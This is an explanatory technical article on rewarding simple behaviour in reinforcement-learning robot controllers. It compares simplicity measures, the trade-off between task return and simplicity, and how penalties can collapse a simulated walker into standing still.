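# Trade-offs between task reward and behavioural simplicity in learned control policies

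## What it means to reward a learned controller for simple behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A computer tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and adjusts the controller to increase the total reward. Engineers training robots this way often add a term to the reward that favours simple behaviour, such as low energy use, smooth motion, or movement that repeatedly retraces the same path. Gillen and Byl (2020), in *Explicitly Encouraging Low Fractional Dimensional Trajectories Via Reinforcement Learning*, did this with simulated robots that could already walk. Most kept walking, with simpler gaits, but some stopped and stood in place.

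### One walker and its vocabulary

The walker is a two-legged figure in a physics simulator, with a torso, two thighs, two lower legs, two feet and six hinges between them. Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, the manual page for a standard version of the figure, describes its inputs, outputs and rewards. The *state* is the walker's condition at one instant, given as 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the six hinge angles, and nine velocities. An *action* is six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each hinge. The *policy* is the rule that maps the state to an action.

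The simulator applies each action for 0.008 seconds, then computes the next state and a reward. An *episode* lasts at most 1,000 such steps, or eight simulated seconds, and ends early if the torso sinks below 0.8 metres or tips too far over. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. For this walker the reward at each step is

$$r_t = 1 + v_t - 0.001\,\lVert a_t\rVert^2,$$

where $v_t$ is forward speed in metres per second and $\lVert a_t\rVert^2$ is the sum of the six squared torques.

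The constant 1 is a *survival bonus*, a reward for every step in which the walker has not fallen, whether or not it moves. Early in training a walker falls almost at once, and the bonus favours policies that fall a little later. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, count it among eight design choices for such environments that strongly affect whether training succeeds. The drawback is that a walker that stands still for a whole episode earns 1,000 points, compared with about 3,000 for one that walks at two metres per second.

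*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) describes one of the simplest training methods that work on such figures, and Gillen and Byl used a version of it. The policy is a table of numbers that multiplies the state to give the action. For this walker, the table has 6 × 17 = 102 entries. The computer picks a small random change to the table, runs one episode with the change added and another with it subtracted, and repeats this for many other random changes. It then shifts the table towards the changes that earned more reward. The figure may be walking after several hundred rounds.

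A *seed* is one training run with its own random numbers, and the same method can give different behaviour on different seeds. Mania and colleagues trained a humanoid figure on 100 seeds. A quarter of the runs reached a set score within 13 minutes and half within 21 minutes, while the rest took longer. Gillen and Byl note that on some seeds the controller never learns to gather a large reward.

### Why engineers add a simplicity term

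The last part of the walker's reward already penalises effort slightly. Full torque at every hinge subtracts 0.006 points a step, or 6 points over an episode that might earn 3,000. With a penalty this small, training tends to find policies that switch their controls between the two extremes, which engineers call *bang-bang control*.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain the pattern with optimal control theory. Suppose that a push $a$, between −1 and 1, changes the state at a rate proportional to $a$, and that $c(a)$ is what the push costs. The best push at any instant maximises

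$$q\,a - c(a),$$

where $q$ stands for how much future reward a unit of push buys at that moment. If pushing costs nothing, this is a straight line in $a$, and a straight line has its highest point at one end. The best push is therefore full force one way or the other, however small $q$ is, unless it is exactly zero. A cost of $|a|$ adds the option of no push at all, which wins when $q$ lies between −1 and 1. A cost of $a^2$ makes moderate pushes optimal, since the maximum then falls at $a = q/2$ until it reaches the limit.

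To test how far this carries over to learned policies, Seyde and colleagues took four learning algorithms and replaced their usual policies with ones that could output only the two extremes. The restricted policies did about as well as the originals on most of the benchmark tasks, but worse where the reward penalised actions. On one task they could swing a pole upright but then incurred a continual penalty for holding it there, because they could not apply a small force. A high benchmark return is therefore poor evidence that a controller moves in a way a real machine could withstand.

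On real machines, bang-bang control wastes energy, wears out parts and causes unwanted vibration, according to Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that it can also stop a robot from doing its task. Their policy for a robot arm, trained on task reward alone, held the hand within 10 centimetres of the target in every simulated trial. On the real arm, it managed this for only about 8 per cent of 36 targets, because the arm oscillated too much to stay near them. A policy trained with an added penalty on changes of action managed it for 72 per cent. The same problem occurs in heating and ventilation systems, where Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*,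 report that smoother policies cut equipment switching by 60 per cent.

### Three ways to write the objective

Write $R$ for the *task return*, the sum of task rewards without any simplicity term, and $C$ for a cost that is low when behaviour is simple. The commonest form subtracts one from the other:

$$\text{maximise } R - \lambda C.$$

The *penalty weight* $\lambda$ is the number of points of return worth giving up to reduce the penalised quantity by one unit. There can be several penalised quantities, each with its own weight. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) scores a climate controller by subtracting discomfort, weighted power use and weighted changes of setting. Ahn and colleagues put their penalty in the training loss rather than the reward, but it is still weighted against the task.

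Gillen and Byl divided instead:

$$\text{maximise } R / D.$$

Their $D$ is the *mesh dimension*, an estimate of how many dimensions the walker's motion fills, which they kept between 1 and half the number of state variables. Dividing the return by $D$ needs no weight, but it still fixes how much return a policy can trade for a lower $D$. A policy that cuts $D$ to a quarter can lose up to three quarters of its return and score no worse than before. If the return is negative, division favours higher-dimensional motion, because a larger $D$ brings the score closer to zero.

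The form that Bohez and colleagues prefer turns the task into a condition:

$$\text{minimise } C \quad \text{subject to} \quad R \ge R_{\min}.$$

Here the designer sets a floor in the units of the task, such as a minimum speed, and the training method finds the exchange rate between task reward and simplicity. If the floor is higher than what doing nothing earns, it excludes the *do-nothing policy*, which makes no progress on the task but scores best or nearly best on simplicity. For the walker, the floor must be above 1,000 points if the survival bonus counts towards $R$.

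### The Pareto front

Each possible policy can be plotted as a point, with cost $C$ on the horizontal axis and task return $R$ on the vertical axis. Standing still is at the far left and fairly low, while a sprint is far to the right and high up. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies for which neither return nor simplicity can improve without the other getting worse. These policies form a rising edge along the upper left of the cloud of points. Farama Foundation's *MO-Walker2D* is a version of the walker built for studying this trade-off, with separate rewards for forward speed and control cost. Adding the two with weights of 1 and 0.001, respectively, gives the ordinary single reward.

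Each policy can be plotted with its complexity on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis. A return floor selects the simplest policy whose return meets the floor. Subtracting $\lambda$ times complexity from return instead selects the policy on the highest line of slope $\lambda$ that still touches a plotted point. When $\lambda$ is large enough, this is the policy that does nothing. If the front, which marks the best return at each level of complexity, bulges upwards, the selected policy moves along it gradually as $\lambda$ grows. If the front sags between standing and sprinting, the choice jumps from sprinting to standing, and no value of $\lambda$ selects a slow walk.

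Bohez and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated four-legged robot, the Minitaur, which was rewarded for forward speed and penalised for motor power. The robot stood still at $\lambda = 0.003$ but ran the whole course at about 1.25 metres per second at $\lambda = 0.001$, and they found it hard to produce a moderate speed with a fixed weight. A sagging front would produce that jump, though the experiment does not establish the front's shape.

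Both axes of the graph show *proxy objectives*, measurable quantities that training optimises in place of the designer's real aim. Forward speed is a proxy for walking, but a policy can gain speed without walking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a walker that, without the rule ending the episode at a fall, dropped at once and slid along on its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground. Gillen and Byl wanted policies whose long-run behaviour an engineer could analyse, and they call fractional dimension a "proxy" for that property. Their stated "meta-goal" was reasonable return together with low dimension, but the computer maximised the ratio $R/D$, which is a different objective.

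### Same return, lower return, collapse

A simplicity term can leave the task return unchanged, lower it, or stop the controller from doing the task at all. Bohez and colleagues got the first two results with one method. They trained some policies on task reward alone and others to minimise control effort while requiring an average reward of at least 0.9 per step, out of a maximum of 1. The figures are averages over the second half of an episode.

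| Task | Task reward only: reward / effort | With the floor: reward / effort |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 1.000 / 1.459 | 0.998 / 0.013 |
| Humanoid, standing | 0.993 / 37.29 | 0.998 / 4.54 |
| Humanoid, walking | 0.984 / 26.82 | 0.903 / 21.60 |

In the two balancing tasks, nearly all the effort was unnecessary, and removing it did not lower the reward. But walking more slowly takes less effort, so in the walking task the policy slowed down until its reward was close to the minimum.

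However, training with a simplicity penalty can lower return more than the simpler behaviour requires. When Ahn and colleagues trained a four-legged figure with a smoothness penalty of constant weight, its mean return fell from 3,656 to 3,129. At double the weight, it fell to 2,572. When they instead raised the weight steadily from zero, with the same average weight as in the 3,129 run, the return was 4,251 and the motion was almost exactly as smooth. The policy that scored 3,129 was therefore well short of the Pareto front, and most of its loss in return came from the training process.

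*Collapse* is the outcome in which training ends at or near the do-nothing policy. It can happen because doing nothing scores best, as a large enough simplicity penalty guarantees, or because training never finds anything better. Seyde and colleagues gave policies a reward only for success, together with a penalty on action. Policies free to choose small actions settled at a return of zero, which Seyde and colleagues attribute to too little exploration: the policies learned to avoid the penalty before they had ever found the reward. Policies restricted to full force could not reduce the penalty this way, and they solved the same tasks. *DTC* (2023) describes a similar problem for legged robots on hard ground, where most attempts fail and a few robots earn more reward on average by staying still.

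A policy can collapse into inactivity even without a simplicity term. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes an entry to a contest for controlling a simulated skeleton in which the original reward penalised not moving so lightly that the agents stood still. The entrants multiplied the penalty by eight. Adding a simplicity term strengthens the existing incentive to stay still, and averaging across runs can hide the result. If three runs in ten collapse and seven keep walking, the mean return looks like a moderate loss in all ten.

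### Simple behaviour and small policies

Simplicity here is a property of what the robot does, not of the policy's size or readability. The policies of Mania and colleagues contain only a table of multipliers, with no neural network, yet they achieved high returns on all the standard walking and running tasks. A table that small can still produce very untidy motion, because the motion comes from the policy and the body acting on each other thousands of times.

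Gillen and Byl's results on the half-cheetah, a simulated running figure, show that a simple controller can behave in a complex way. They divided the space of possible states into small boxes and counted how many the runner entered. Before they added the simplicity term, one linear policy entered a new box at each of 10,000 steps. After further training with the term, a linear policy of the same size produced a gait that repeated every five steps and needed only five boxes. They point out that such a tight cycle can exist only in a simulation without noise; with noise, the improvement was smaller but still clear. It is easier to construct a complex controller that behaves simply, since a network with a million weights can always output zero torque.

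## Choosing a measure of simplicity and scoring the do-nothing policy on it

An engineer who wants simple behaviour has to choose how to measure it. The candidate measures fall into five families: effort, smoothness, how much actions depend on the state, how well a sequence of actions compresses, and how many dimensions the motion fills. A robot that does nothing gets the best possible score on most of them. But "doing nothing" can mean holding a pose, lying limp or repeating one command indefinitely, and the measures give these different scores.

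### Effort

The most direct measure adds up the torques. Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025), in *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, use

$$e = \sum_{m=1}^{M} |\tau_m|,$$

where $\tau_m$ is the torque at motor $m$ and $M$ is the number of motors. They want to reduce the current drawn from the battery, which they cannot measure in simulation but which is proportional to torque. The absolute value is there because a motor draws current whichever way it pushes.

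The walker's standard reward penalises squared torques instead, which favours spreading the work over many joints. A torque of 1 at one hinge and torques of 0.5 at two hinges have the same sum of absolute values, but their sums of squares are 1 and 0.5 respectively.

Other engineers penalise mechanical power, which is torque times the speed $\omega$ at which the joint turns. It is zero for any joint that is not moving, however hard the motor is pushing. The electrical power that a motor takes is roughly

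$$P \approx \tau\omega + c\,\tau^2,$$

where $c\,\tau^2$ is the heat lost in the motor's windings. For a robot holding a pose, only the heat remains. Measurements by Peri and colleagues on the Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, show how much a standing robot can draw. Under the factory controller, standing took 87 per cent as much torque as walking and 62 per cent as much current. A penalty on mechanical power would have counted the standing robot's effort as almost nothing.

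Standing therefore does not minimise summed torque, and the torque it needs depends on posture. One of the paper's simulated policies learned to hold its body as high as it could, which reduced the torque per step but meant it had to take short, rapid steps. Lying limp needs no torque. In the same paper, a rival training method minimised energy so strongly that a simulated humanoid fell over, making little use of its motors.

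The score also depends on whether the engineer totals the effort over an episode or averages it over steps. A walker that falls at step 50 ends its episode and adds no more effort, so its total can be very low even if its average effort per step is high.

### Smoothness

Smoothness penalties usually compare each action with the one before. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) reports the mean squared change,

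$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert^2 .$$

A hinge whose torque flips between −1 and 1 scores 4 if it flips at every step and 0.4 if it flips every ten steps. One whose torque follows a sine wave with a period of 50 steps scores about 0.008. Any constant action scores zero, even full torque, so a motionless robot gets the best score however much torque it applies. Some tasks need abrupt changes of action. In the same paper, a large penalty on action change helped simulated figures imitate most of the motions better but made training fail on a backflip.

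Ahn and colleagues describe a variant, Grad-CAPS, that penalises changes in how much the action changes from one step to the next. Neither a steadily rising action nor standing still then incurs a penalty. They also cite earlier reports that adding a penalty on action change to the reward can make actions oscillate more when task rewards are rare, so training does not always move towards the behaviour that minimises the penalty.

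The other way to define smoothness looks at the policy rather than at one run of it. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) gives the usual definition. A policy $f$ is *Lipschitz continuous* if some number $L$ satisfies

$$\lVert f(x) - f(y)\rVert \le L\,\lVert x - y\rVert$$

for every pair of states $x$ and $y$. The smallest such $L$ is the policy's *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how sharply its actions vary with the state. For a policy that is just a table of multipliers, it is the table's largest singular value, the most that the table can stretch any input. For a neural network, the paper divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which keeps the whole network's constant under control.

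Since $\lVert a_{t+1}-a_t\rVert \le L\,\lVert s_{t+1}-s_t\rVert$, a small $L$ limits how fast actions change only relative to how fast the state changes, so a sprinting robot can still change its torques quickly.

Many methods penalise both kinds of roughness. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced the best known, called CAPS, and *L2C2* (2022) writes its penalty as

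$$\frac{\lambda_T}{2}\lVert \mu(s)-\mu(s')\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_S}{2}\lVert \mu(s)-\mu(\tilde s)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the policy's average action in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and $\tilde s$ is a copy of $s$ with random noise added. The CAPS paper hypothesised that comparing successive actions would be enough in a well-modelled simulator, while comparing actions in similar states would help on a real robot. Later methods mostly differ in how they pick $\tilde s$. *L2C2* takes a point between $s$ and $s'$, and *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) uses the environment's distribution of next states.

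A third form appears in *DAMP* (2026), which trains a humanoid to walk with the penalty

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_s \log \pi(a\mid s)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability, or probability density, with which the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$. Policies of this kind draw each action at random from a bell curve centred on $\mu(s)$. If the curve has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every joint and in every state, the expectation equals the squared sensitivity of $\mu$ to the state, divided by $\sigma^2$. A policy can therefore lower this penalty by reacting less or by acting more randomly. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier humanoid work with such penalties typically set one limit for all directions of the state. A robot that should react strongly to tilting but weakly to a knee's speed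 gets the same limit for both.

A motionless robot's sensitivity score depends on how it keeps still. A robot lying on the floor can output a constant action, which gives $L = 0$. A robot balancing upright must respond to a tilt with a corrective torque, so its $L$ is above zero even if nothing disturbs it and its actions never change. The penalty on successive actions is zero for both robots. *L2C2* points out that this penalty requires each action to stay close to the next along the whole trajectory, which holds the policy near a single stationary policy.

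### Mutual information between state and action

*Mutual information* measures how much an observer could learn about the robot's action by looking at its state. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy's complexity this way:

$$I(S;A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s) - \log p(a)\right],$$

where $p(a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ overall, across all the states it visits.

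In a maze with four possible moves, a policy that picks one move with certainty in each state, and uses all four equally often overall, has $\pi(a\mid s)=1$ for the move it picks and $p(a)=1/4$. Its mutual information is $\log_2 1 - \log_2 \tfrac14 = 2$ bits. A policy that always moves right has $p(\text{right})=1$ and scores zero. A policy that picks uniformly at random in every state also scores zero, because $\pi(a\mid s)$ and $p(a)$ are both 1/4.

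Zero mutual information therefore means that the policy ignores the state, but the agent may still move. The two mazes that Wu and Sims used have no action for staying put, so a policy with zero mutual information either wanders at random or moves in one direction until it reaches a wall or a hazard. A robot that lies still with a constant action also scores zero, while a robot that balances against disturbances scores higher because its torques depend on its tilt.

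To train with this measure, Wu and Sims subtract the cost from the reward at each step:

$$\hat r_t = r_t - \lambda\left(\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t) - \log p(a_t)\right).$$

They estimate $p(a)$ during training, starting from equal values for all actions. After each step, they multiply every entry by $1-\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a small number, and add $\kappa$ to the entry for the action just taken. The cost of a single step can be negative when the policy takes an action that it chooses less often in this state than elsewhere, but the average cost over actions cannot be negative. As they raised $\lambda$, the average cost fell to almost zero in much of the maze but stayed higher beside the holes and along the path above a cliff, where a wrong move loses a lot of reward.

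The estimate of $p(a)$ decides how the do-nothing policy scores. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, use the fact that replacing $p$ by any other distribution $q$ can only raise the average cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)-\log q(a)\right] = I(S;A) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The last term, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise. If $q$ is fixed at 1/4 for each move, the divergence for the policy that always moves right is 2 bits instead of zero. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used training method, has a fixed, uniform $q$ of this kind, which rewards the agent for acting randomly so that it keeps exploring. A constant action gets the worst possible score under SAC's term but the best under MIRACLE, Leibfried and Grau-Moya's method, which lets $q$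 adapt to the agent's own habits.

The mutual information is easier to calculate for deterministic policies. Because the state fixes the action, the mutual information equals the entropy of the actions, which depends only on how often each one occurs. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, estimated this entropy by sorting the actions from 50 episodes into bins and counting them. The count does not depend on the order of the actions, so a regular rhythm scores the same as the same actions shuffled.

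*Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Serfilippi, Franceschelli and colleagues, 2025) defines complexity differently, as the entropy of the policy's action distribution in a state multiplied by that distribution's squared distance from uniform. This product is zero both for a policy that always takes the same action and for one that chooses completely at random. The method adds it to the objective as a bonus, to keep some randomness in the policy, so a fixed action earns no bonus.

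### Compressibility of action sequences

A walking robot repeats its movements, and Saanum and colleagues wanted a measure that counts this repetition as simplicity. They illustrate it with a grid on which the shortest route alternates between up and right. MIRACLE, which treats each action separately, tended to go all the way up and then all the way right, while the agents rewarded for compressible action sequences took the alternating route.

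Their first method, called SPAC, trains a second network alongside the policy to predict the next action from the last $\tau$ actions. The reward becomes

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \lambda\left(\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t) - \log \phi(a_t\mid a_{t-\tau},\dots,a_{t-1})\right),$$

where $\phi$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the action. This is the mutual-information cost with $p(a)$ replaced by a forecast. Its average is zero when the predictor, knowing only past actions, forecasts as well as the policy's own probabilities do.

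A motionless agent scores zero on this measure once the predictor has learned that it stays still. So does an agent that walks in a fixed rhythm, since its recent actions reveal where it is in the cycle. As Saanum and colleagues note, the measure encourages the agent to seek out states in which its actions will be predictable, and to act in ways that signal what it will do next. Some SPAC policies held certain joints at a constant value for whole episodes and switched others between two extremes. The score also depends on the predictor, because a powerful enough network could learn to predict a complicated sequence.

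LZ-SAC replaces the trained predictor with LZ4, an ordinary program for compressing files. Write $g$ for the compressor. The method computes

$$\delta_t = \operatorname{len} g(a_{t-\tau},\dots,a_{t-1}) - \operatorname{len} g(a_{t-\tau},\dots,a_t),$$

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \lambda\left(\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t) - \delta_t\right).$$

The quantity $-\delta_t$ is the length that the new action adds to the compressed sequence. LZ4 replaces repeated stretches with instructions to go back some distance and copy. A constant sequence becomes one symbol and one copy instruction, and a cycle of five different actions becomes five symbols and one copy instruction. In both cases, a further step adds almost nothing, while a random sequence keeps adding new symbols.

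Torques are continuous, so Saanum and colleagues multiply them by 100 and round down before compressing them. This puts zero on the boundary between two symbols, so a torque of 0.001 becomes 0 and a torque of −0.001 becomes −1. A robot whose torques fluctuate slightly around zero therefore produces an irregular string, whereas the same fluctuations around 0.505 produce a constant one.

The $\log \pi$ part of the penalty, which LZ-SAC inherits from SAC, discourages constant action. If the policy draws each torque from a bell curve, each tenfold narrowing of the curve raises the average $\log\pi$ by about 2.3 per joint. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight that Saanum and colleagues used for most tasks, this adds a penalty worth 0.23 points of reward per joint at every step. Narrowing the curve may shorten the compressed sequence, but only until every action falls into the same 0.01-wide bin. Further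 narrowing raises $\log\pi$ without shortening the sequence. The policy with the lowest total penalty therefore keeps some randomness.

That does not protect the task, because Saanum and colleagues turned off the policy's randomness in their main tests and used its central action. A policy whose random actions were centred on zero torque in training would output exactly zero torque in those tests.

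### Mesh dimension

The four families of measures so far score a robot's actions or its policy. Gillen and Byl's mesh dimension scores the states that the robot's body passes through. When the state space is divided into boxes of side $d$, the motion enters some number of them, $N(d)$. If $N(d)$ grows in proportion to $d^{-D}$ as $d$ shrinks, $D$ is the motion's *box-counting dimension*. Halving $d$ doubles the count for a line and quadruples it for a surface.

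Gillen and Byl compute it from a single episode:

1. Run the policy for an episode and discard the first 200 steps, in which the robot is still settling into its gait.
2. Rescale each state variable, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over all the states seen so far in training.
3. Choose a box size $d$, starting at 0.01. Divide each variable by $d$, round to the nearest whole number and multiply by $d$ again. The result is a label for the box that contains the state.
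4. Store the labels in a hash table, a structure that finds any entry in roughly constant time, and count the different ones.
5. Divide $d$ by 1.5 and count again, until the number of boxes reaches four fifths of the number of states or $d$ reaches $10^{-9}$. Then multiply $d$ by 1.5 repeatedly, counting each time, until one box holds every state.
6. Plot $\log N$ against $\log (1/d)$. The slope of a straight line fitted to all the points is the *lower mesh dimension*. The steepest slope between neighbouring points is the *upper mesh dimension*.
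7. Clip the result to between 1 and half the number of state variables, which is 8.5 for the walker.

The hash table makes this computationally practical during training. Earlier methods compared every new state with every stored one, so the number of comparisons grew with the square of the number of states.

The lower estimate tends to be too low because the fit includes flat stretches of the plot. The plot is flat at large box sizes, where one box holds every state, and at very small sizes, where each state already has its own box and the count stops growing. The upper estimate tends to be too high because a single jump in the plot can determine it.

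As a small example, suppose that only the angle and speed of one of the walker's hinges can change. A steady swing traces a circle of radius 1 in the rescaled values. The example compares this swing with a gait that jumps between five evenly spaced points on that circle, and with a walker that does not move. The last two columns use Gillen and Byl's sequence of box sizes.

| Motion | Boxes, $d=0.2$ | Boxes, $d=0.1$ | Boxes, $d=0.05$ | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
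|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full circle | 40 | 80 | 160 | about 1 | 4.0 |
| Five repeated states | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.01 | 1.7 |
| Single point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The number of boxes needed to cover the circle doubles each time the box size halves, as expected for a line. The circle's upper estimate is 4.0 because the count rises from 1 to 5 as $d$ falls from 2.9 to 1.9, and $\log 5/\log 1.5 \approx 4.0$. Five boxes are always enough to cover the five repeated states, however small the boxes are.

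After clipping, all three motions have a lower mesh dimension of 1, so an exactly repeating gait and a smooth closed loop score as well as standing still. On the upper estimate, the clipped scores are 4.0, 1.7 and 1, so standing still scores best. Switching from the lower to the upper estimate therefore adds an incentive for the walker to stop, even if nothing else changes.

The floor of 1 is also essential to Gillen and Byl's objective, $R/D$. A motionless walker has an unclipped dimension of zero, so without the floor its 1,000 survival points would be divided by zero and standing still would be infinitely good. They say they clip the dimension to keep such degenerate trajectories from disrupting training, and to stop agents from falling over immediately to get a low score.

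Noise can raise the do-nothing policy's score well above 1. When a standing robot trembles in many variables at once, its states form a small cloud rather than a single point. The procedure keeps shrinking the boxes until most states have their own, so the boxes eventually become small enough to separate the states within the cloud.

The dimension of one trajectory can also differ greatly from that of all the states a robot might reach. In *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gillen and Byl (2020) recorded the state of a simulated one-legged hopper at the top of each hop and simulated 100 different pushes from there. They added every new state it reached at the top of the next hop and repeated the process until no new boxes appeared. One policy trained without a dimension term had a dimension of 1.38 along its trajectory but 3.83 over this reachable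 set. A hopper that stood still would never reach the top of a hop, so it would have no score.

Gillen and Byl tried a cheaper substitute that needs no boxes. For one state variable $X$, let $V(l)$ be the average of $|X_i - X_{i-l}|^p$, the change over $l$ steps raised to a power $p$ of 1 or 2. The estimate is

$$D = 2 - \frac{\log V(2) - \log V(1)}{p\,\log 2}.$$

A variable that changes steadily moves twice as far in two steps as in one, which gives $D=1$. For pure noise, $V(2)=V(1)$ and $D=2$. For a motionless variable, $V=0$, so $D$ is undefined because the formula takes the logarithm of zero. Experiments showed that training could lower this estimate without much effect on the mesh dimension, so the estimate is a poor substitute for the mesh dimension.

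### Scoring the do-nothing policy before training

The table below scores four behaviours of a single hinge using all five families of simplicity measures. The standing robot holds a constant torque of 0.2. The walking robot repeats the torque cycle 1, 0.3, −0.8, −0.8, 0.3, and its body goes through the same five states each cycle. The last robot chooses between torques of −1 and 1 by tossing a coin.

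| Measure | Standing | Lying limp | Five-step gait | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute torque | 0.2 | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Mean squared change of torque | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0 | 1.52 | 0 |
| New information per step given past actions (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower mesh dimension, clipped | 1 | 1 | 1 | depends on the body |

Effort is the only measure that scores standing and lying limp differently. Torque change and mutual information both penalise the perfect gait for moving, however regular it is, so the task reward has to offset that penalty at every step. Mutual information also gives the coin-tossing robot a perfect score. Compressibility and the lower mesh dimension score the perfect gait the same as standing, so any task reward for moving forward makes walking the better policy.

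Real gaits do not repeat exactly, and standing still regains an advantage to the extent that they vary. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics Through Entropy Rate Minimization* uses a related measure, the entropy rate of the trajectory, which is the average amount of new information in each state given the states before it. In a noise-free simulation, this measure gives standing still no advantage, but only because every deterministic policy has an entropy rate of zero, whether it stands, walks or thrashes about.

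An engineer should score the do-nothing policy before training starts. For a legged robot, this means trying at least zero torque, a held pose and an immediate fall, since any of them may score as the simplest, and comparing them with a controller that does the task, if one exists. All of them should be run through the same code that will compute the score in training, because several awkward cases show up only there: a logarithm of zero, a torque that sits on the edge of a bin, or a walker that falls before step 200 and leaves no states to count.

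## What simpler behaviour is good for

Simple behaviour sometimes achieves the same return as more complex behaviour, as in the pole-balancing task of Bohez and colleagues. When it lowers return, an engineer needs to know what benefits it brings. Researchers have claimed that simpler policies learn better, withstand noise and altered conditions, and are easier to analyse. Later experiments have cast doubt on the first claim, and the gains in robustness are often small.

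### Compression and return

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, limited how much information a policy takes from its sensors. In their method, RPC, an encoder network turns each state $s$ into a code $z$, and the policy chooses its action from the code alone. Another network predicts the next code from the present code and action. The reward becomes

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \lambda\left(\log \phi(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1}) - \log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\right),$$

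where $\phi$ is the probability of the code under the encoder and $m$ its probability under the predictor. The penalty measures the information in the new state that the agent could not have predicted. The engineer sets a budget of bits, and training adjusts $\lambda$ until the policy keeps to it.

With a budget of 0.3 bits per observation, a simulated walker trained with RPC scored 3,562 points. A method using a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, scored 1,978, and methods that compress each observation separately scored about 530. These figures only compare ways of compressing a policy, so they are not evidence that compressing one is worthwhile. Eysenbach and colleagues say the main limitation of policies that use few bits is lower reward on the training task, and they doubt that anyone can remove it.

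Two years later, Saanum and colleagues reported that a simplicity term could raise return. They trained LZ-SAC, SPAC, MIRACLE and plain SAC on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems, with five seeds and one million steps per task. LZ-SAC, which penalises action sequences that compress badly, learned faster than SAC on most tasks, often finished higher, and at worst matched it. To check whether LZ-SAC had gained merely by acting less randomly, they halved SAC's incentive to act randomly, but the gap remained and SAC often did worse.

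SPAC did well on two tasks, swinging up a jointed pendulum and swimming like a fish, but on the hopper, cheetah and walker tasks its return was only about 75 per cent of LZ-SAC's. SPAC learns its own predictor of actions, whereas LZ4, the compressor LZ-SAC uses, needs no training. Saanum and colleagues attribute SPAC's lower return to the time its predictor needs to learn any new pattern of movement, during which SPAC penalises useful changes too.

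SPAC looks better on return per bit, which is the return divided by the entropy of the actions. It had the highest ratio on five tasks, and LZ-SAC had the highest on the other three. But a policy that scores 75 points with one bit has a higher ratio than one that scores 100 with two, and a motionless policy with any positive return has an infinite ratio because its entropy is zero. The ratio is useful only to an engineer who has to limit the number of bits.

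*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) retests the older methods with 20 seeds and introduces a new one, TERL. TERL's predictor estimates each action from codes for the states before and after it and from the previous action. The method therefore allows actions to depend on the state, as long as they are easy to predict from it. The table gives mean returns.

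| Task | SAC | LZ-SAC | RPC | TERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 humanoid, walking | 85 | 5 | 26 | 137 |
| Hopper, standing | 683 | 593 | 568 | 920 |
| Walker, walking | 962 | 939 | 940 | 972 |
| Cheetah, running | 811 | 787 | 772 | 842 |
| Humanoid, walking | 317 | 1 | 53 | 479 |
| Quadruped, walking | 738 | 595 | 842 | 918 |

LZ-SAC scored below SAC on all six tasks. On the three that were also in the 2023 study (hopper standing, cheetah running and quadruped walking), the confidence intervals overlap, so the new results don't confirm LZ-SAC's advantage, but they don't establish that it hurts performance either. On the two humanoid tasks, LZ-SAC learned almost nothing. Tuning may explain part of the disagreement, since Saanum and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for every agent, while You and colleagues describe tuning it only for TERL.

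TERL beat SAC on every task, and clearly on all but cheetah running. You et al. attribute this to TERL's more predictable actions, but the small weight $\lambda$ they gave predictability makes this doubtful. On five tasks $\lambda$ was 0.00001. At that weight, raising the log-probability of every action by 10 adds only 0.1 points to a 1,000-step episode, whereas TERL gained 237 points on hopper standing. On the walker, increasing $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.001 shrank the compressed recordings of its motion by only 2 per cent. Some of the gain may come from other parts of the method, such as the encoder.

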